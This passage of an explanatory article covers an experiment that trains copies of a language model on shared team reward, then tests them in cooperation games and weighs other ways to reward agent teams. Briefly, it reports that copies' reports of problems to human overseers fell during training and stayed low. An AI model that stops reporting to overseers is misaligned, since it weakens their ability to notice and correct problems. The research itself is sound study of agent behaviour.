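The researchers then tested the model in games it had not trained on, using ten checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) from step 50 to step 200. In the public-goods game, each agent decides how much of an endowment to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Some versions let agents punish one another afterwards. In the stag hunt, eight agents each choose stag or hare. Choosing hare guarantees 4 tokens, while choosing stag earns more if at least six agents choose it and the hunt fails otherwise.

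Another game divides eight agents into two teams. Each agent can keep its tokens, give them to its own team, spend them against the other team or put them into a pool that benefits all eight. In the self-sacrifice scenario, eight crew members are trapped underwater with enough air for six. Everyone will die unless two of them leave, which looks like certain death for those two.

| Measure | First test (step 50) | In between | Last tests |
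|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: share of endowment contributed | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 50–53% |
| The same, with punishment | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Stag hunt: share choosing stag | 98% | Steady fall after step 100 | 56% |
| Two teams: tokens spent against the rivals | 56% | About 2% at steps 150–165 | 10–12% |
| Two teams: tokens given to the pool for all eight | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |
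| Self-sacrifice: average survivors | 5.23 | 5.60 at steps 186–190 | 5.10 |

In another game, where the copies shared a fishery, they asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable catch at every checkpoint, and the stock never collapsed. The researchers also ran three scenarios in which copies could report a problem to human overseers. In two of them, reports fell during training and stayed low, although the copies continued to refuse harmful actions.

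### Did loyalty to the group carry over?

Pooled training does not appear to have taught the copies to value their group's total in every setting. If it had, they should have contributed nearly everything in the public-goods game, with or without punishment, because each contribution adds more to the group's total than it takes from the giver. They came closest to doing so at step 100, but by step 150 they were keeping more than two-thirds of their endowment, and at step 200 they contributed about as much as at step 50. Over the same period, helping teammates had become much more common in the training tasks.

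Every checkpoint contributed generously at first, but from step 150 onwards, no agent contributed in the final round in 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. A contribution in the final round can't earn anything in return. When holding back led to punishment, contributions stayed above 90%. The later checkpoints seem to have become better at identifying when contributing would benefit them, which fits a policy that pursues whatever reward the current task offers. In training, that reward was the organisation's total, but in the game each agent had its own tokens.

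This explanation is incomplete, since a purely selfish player would never have contributed half its endowment in a game without punishment. The copies' written reasoning didn't become more selfish either. In the stag hunt, the share of agents using openly self-interested language fell from 30% at step 50 to 18–25% in the last tests.

The decline in stag hunting is poor evidence of disloyalty. In one game at step 180, four of the eight agents had hunted stag in the first round and failed. If only one more agent had switched to stag, the group would still have been one hunter short, and that agent would have given up 4 tokens for nothing. So even an agent that cared only about the group's total should have hunted hare unless it expected others to switch. Both passages of reasoning that the researchers quote from this game are about whether others would switch.

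Copies in the same group also seem to have influenced one another. If each had chosen stag independently with a probability of 56%, six or more would have done so in about 24% of rounds, but the groups succeeded in an average of 1.47 of three rounds, or 49%. Most copies must have chosen stag in some groups, while many did not in others.

The growing caution could also come from a part of the training unrelated to pooling. For tasks about building up wealth, such as betting and trading, the researchers used a different objective, designed to make the model avoid ruin. Practice at avoiding ruin might well teach a model to prefer a guaranteed hare. The researchers don't test this, but they report that the share of agents whose reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to at least 96%.

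The two-team game comes closest to making an agent choose between its own team and all the copies of itself. Both teams ran on the same weights, so a policy that favoured agents with its own weights should have used the pool for all eight agents. It hardly ever did, and at step 50 the agents spent more than half their tokens against the other team. But the reasoning quoted in the paper never mentions that the teams shared weights, so the agents may not have known.

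Team loyalty does not explain the results well either. When the copies stopped attacking their rivals, they gave some of the tokens they saved to their own team, but the share they kept for themselves rose from 20% to between 47% and 58%. They may have stopped because they felt more goodwill towards the other team, or equally because they better understood that attacks wasted tokens.

Self-sacrifice is the best evidence that copies would give something up for others. At every checkpoint, some agents left to save the rest, and through step 190 enough of them left in time in all 270 games. The number who left unnecessarily, beyond the two required, fell from 0.73 per game at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. But the copies were most eager to leave at step 50, early in training, so their willingness may have come from the human writing that the model learned from before this training, which contains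 many people who die for their companions. Pooled reward may only have taught the copies to organise their sacrifices.

The crew first failed at step 200, in two of 30 games. In both, most of the agents picked by lot declined to go, nobody replaced them, and the air ran out. One of these agents had written that it was happy to go if the group thought it should, but it was still aboard a week later. The two failures are weak evidence of a decline, because two failures scattered at random over all 300 games would fall in the same checkpoint about one time in ten.

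### What the experiment could not separate

General Reasoning's experiment does not show how much pooled reward contributed to the rise from 10% to 60%. The researchers trained one model once. They had too little computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, and they did not train a team on individual reward. An organisation whose members were rewarded separately might also have offered more help as it became more skilled, particularly if they were all building the same program.

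Each checkpoint played 30 games, which gives a standard error of 9 percentage points for a result that occurs in about half of them. That is precise enough to show that the large swings in the public-goods game are real, but not why they happened. Nobody knows whether a second training run would also have peaked at step 100.

The games also began late, with no test before step 50, so we can't tell whether the first 50 steps had already changed the copies, or whether 98% would have hunted stag without any pooled training. The researchers warn that the examples from GLM-5.2, the model's earlier training on human text, and the built-in chief executive could all have influenced what they observed. For example, the model may have learned from text about companies that colleagues offer to help.

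### Other ways to reward a team

Most developers of language-model teams have avoided giving every copy the same unaltered reward. In Kimi K2.5, Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, the agent that hands out work. The system can run up to 100 sub-agents, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field. *Avalon-M1* reports that Moonshot froze the sub-agents' weights because it was hard to tell which agent deserved credit and because joint training was unstable. The orchestrator can learn to delegate well, but the frozen sub-agents can't learn to help one another, however the designers divide the reward.

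DeepSeek added a collaboration bonus and a penalty for taking too long to the team's outcome reward, as *Avalon-M1* also reports. The bonus makes cooperation harder to interpret, because if copies that receive it help one another more, they may have learned that helping improves the result or only that it earns the bonus.

The company's paper, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a lead agent that can start each teammate with either a blank memory or a snapshot of the lead's completed work. A teammate started from a snapshot shares the lead's past as well as its weights, so it is much more like the copies in the philosophers' examples than a Dota hero was.

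Other methods try to work out each agent's contribution. In *Stronger Together*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual way of comparing attempts is a problem because agents with different roles, or at different turns, respond to different prompts. *Avalon-M1* lists their work among methods that calculate advantages separately for each agent or turn. Another method it cites estimates what the result would have been without a particular agent.

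Crediting an agent for its contribution is different from giving it an individual reward. Suppose a team receives a reward of 10 and would have received 7 without one of its members. Crediting that member with 3 removes much of the noise that its teammates add to its signal. Its best action is still the one that raises the team's reward most, because its choice doesn't affect the 7. Rewarding it for its own results, as OpenAI Five did at a low τ, changes which actions are best. A designer can therefore make credit more precise without leading agents to favor their own results over the team's.

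### A team trained both ways

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, ran the kind of control that Avalon-M1 lacked. They trained teams of four copies of a small language model, with no chief executive or assigned roles. In the main version, all four copies received one team reward. In the control, the copies could still send messages and learned together, but each received a reward for its own success.

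The team reward is 1 if at least one copy finds the answer and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty of up to 0.25 for the tokens the team used. A team that succeeds with half its allowed tokens gets 0.875. This differs from team spirit, which would average the copies' results. If one copy in four solved a problem, the average would be 0.25, and it would reach 1 only if all four solved it. Jha and colleagues avoided an average because it would encourage every copy to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. Under their rule, a second correct answer adds nothing to the reward, so the copies do better by dividing the search.

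In one of the two tasks, individual reward makes sharing a dilemma. Each of the four copies holds a private number, and to succeed, a copy must submit all four numbers in order. Sending its own number uses tokens and improves only its teammates' chances, so a copy gains nothing unless they send theirs in return. But if no copy sends its number, none can succeed. With team reward, a copy gets credit for its message whenever any of the four succeeds.

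In the other task, the copies search a maze of rooms for an exit. Each explores a separate instance of the maze, so its discoveries help its teammates only if it reports them. Copies that could communicate repeated nearly 50% less of one another's work.

Jha and colleagues report that teams with shared reward learned to coordinate where teams with individual reward, which created a social dilemma that undermined cooperation, failed. As in the two-copy prisoner's dilemma, sharing weights was not enough to make the copies cooperate.

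The result comes from models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, which are tiny by current standards, and from tasks that consist mostly of sharing information. The main version's prompt also described the shared objective and suggested useful kinds of messages, so those copies did not have to discover cooperation from reward alone. The experiment tests only the two extremes, with no mix of individual and team reward, so it can't show how much reward sharing would have been enough.
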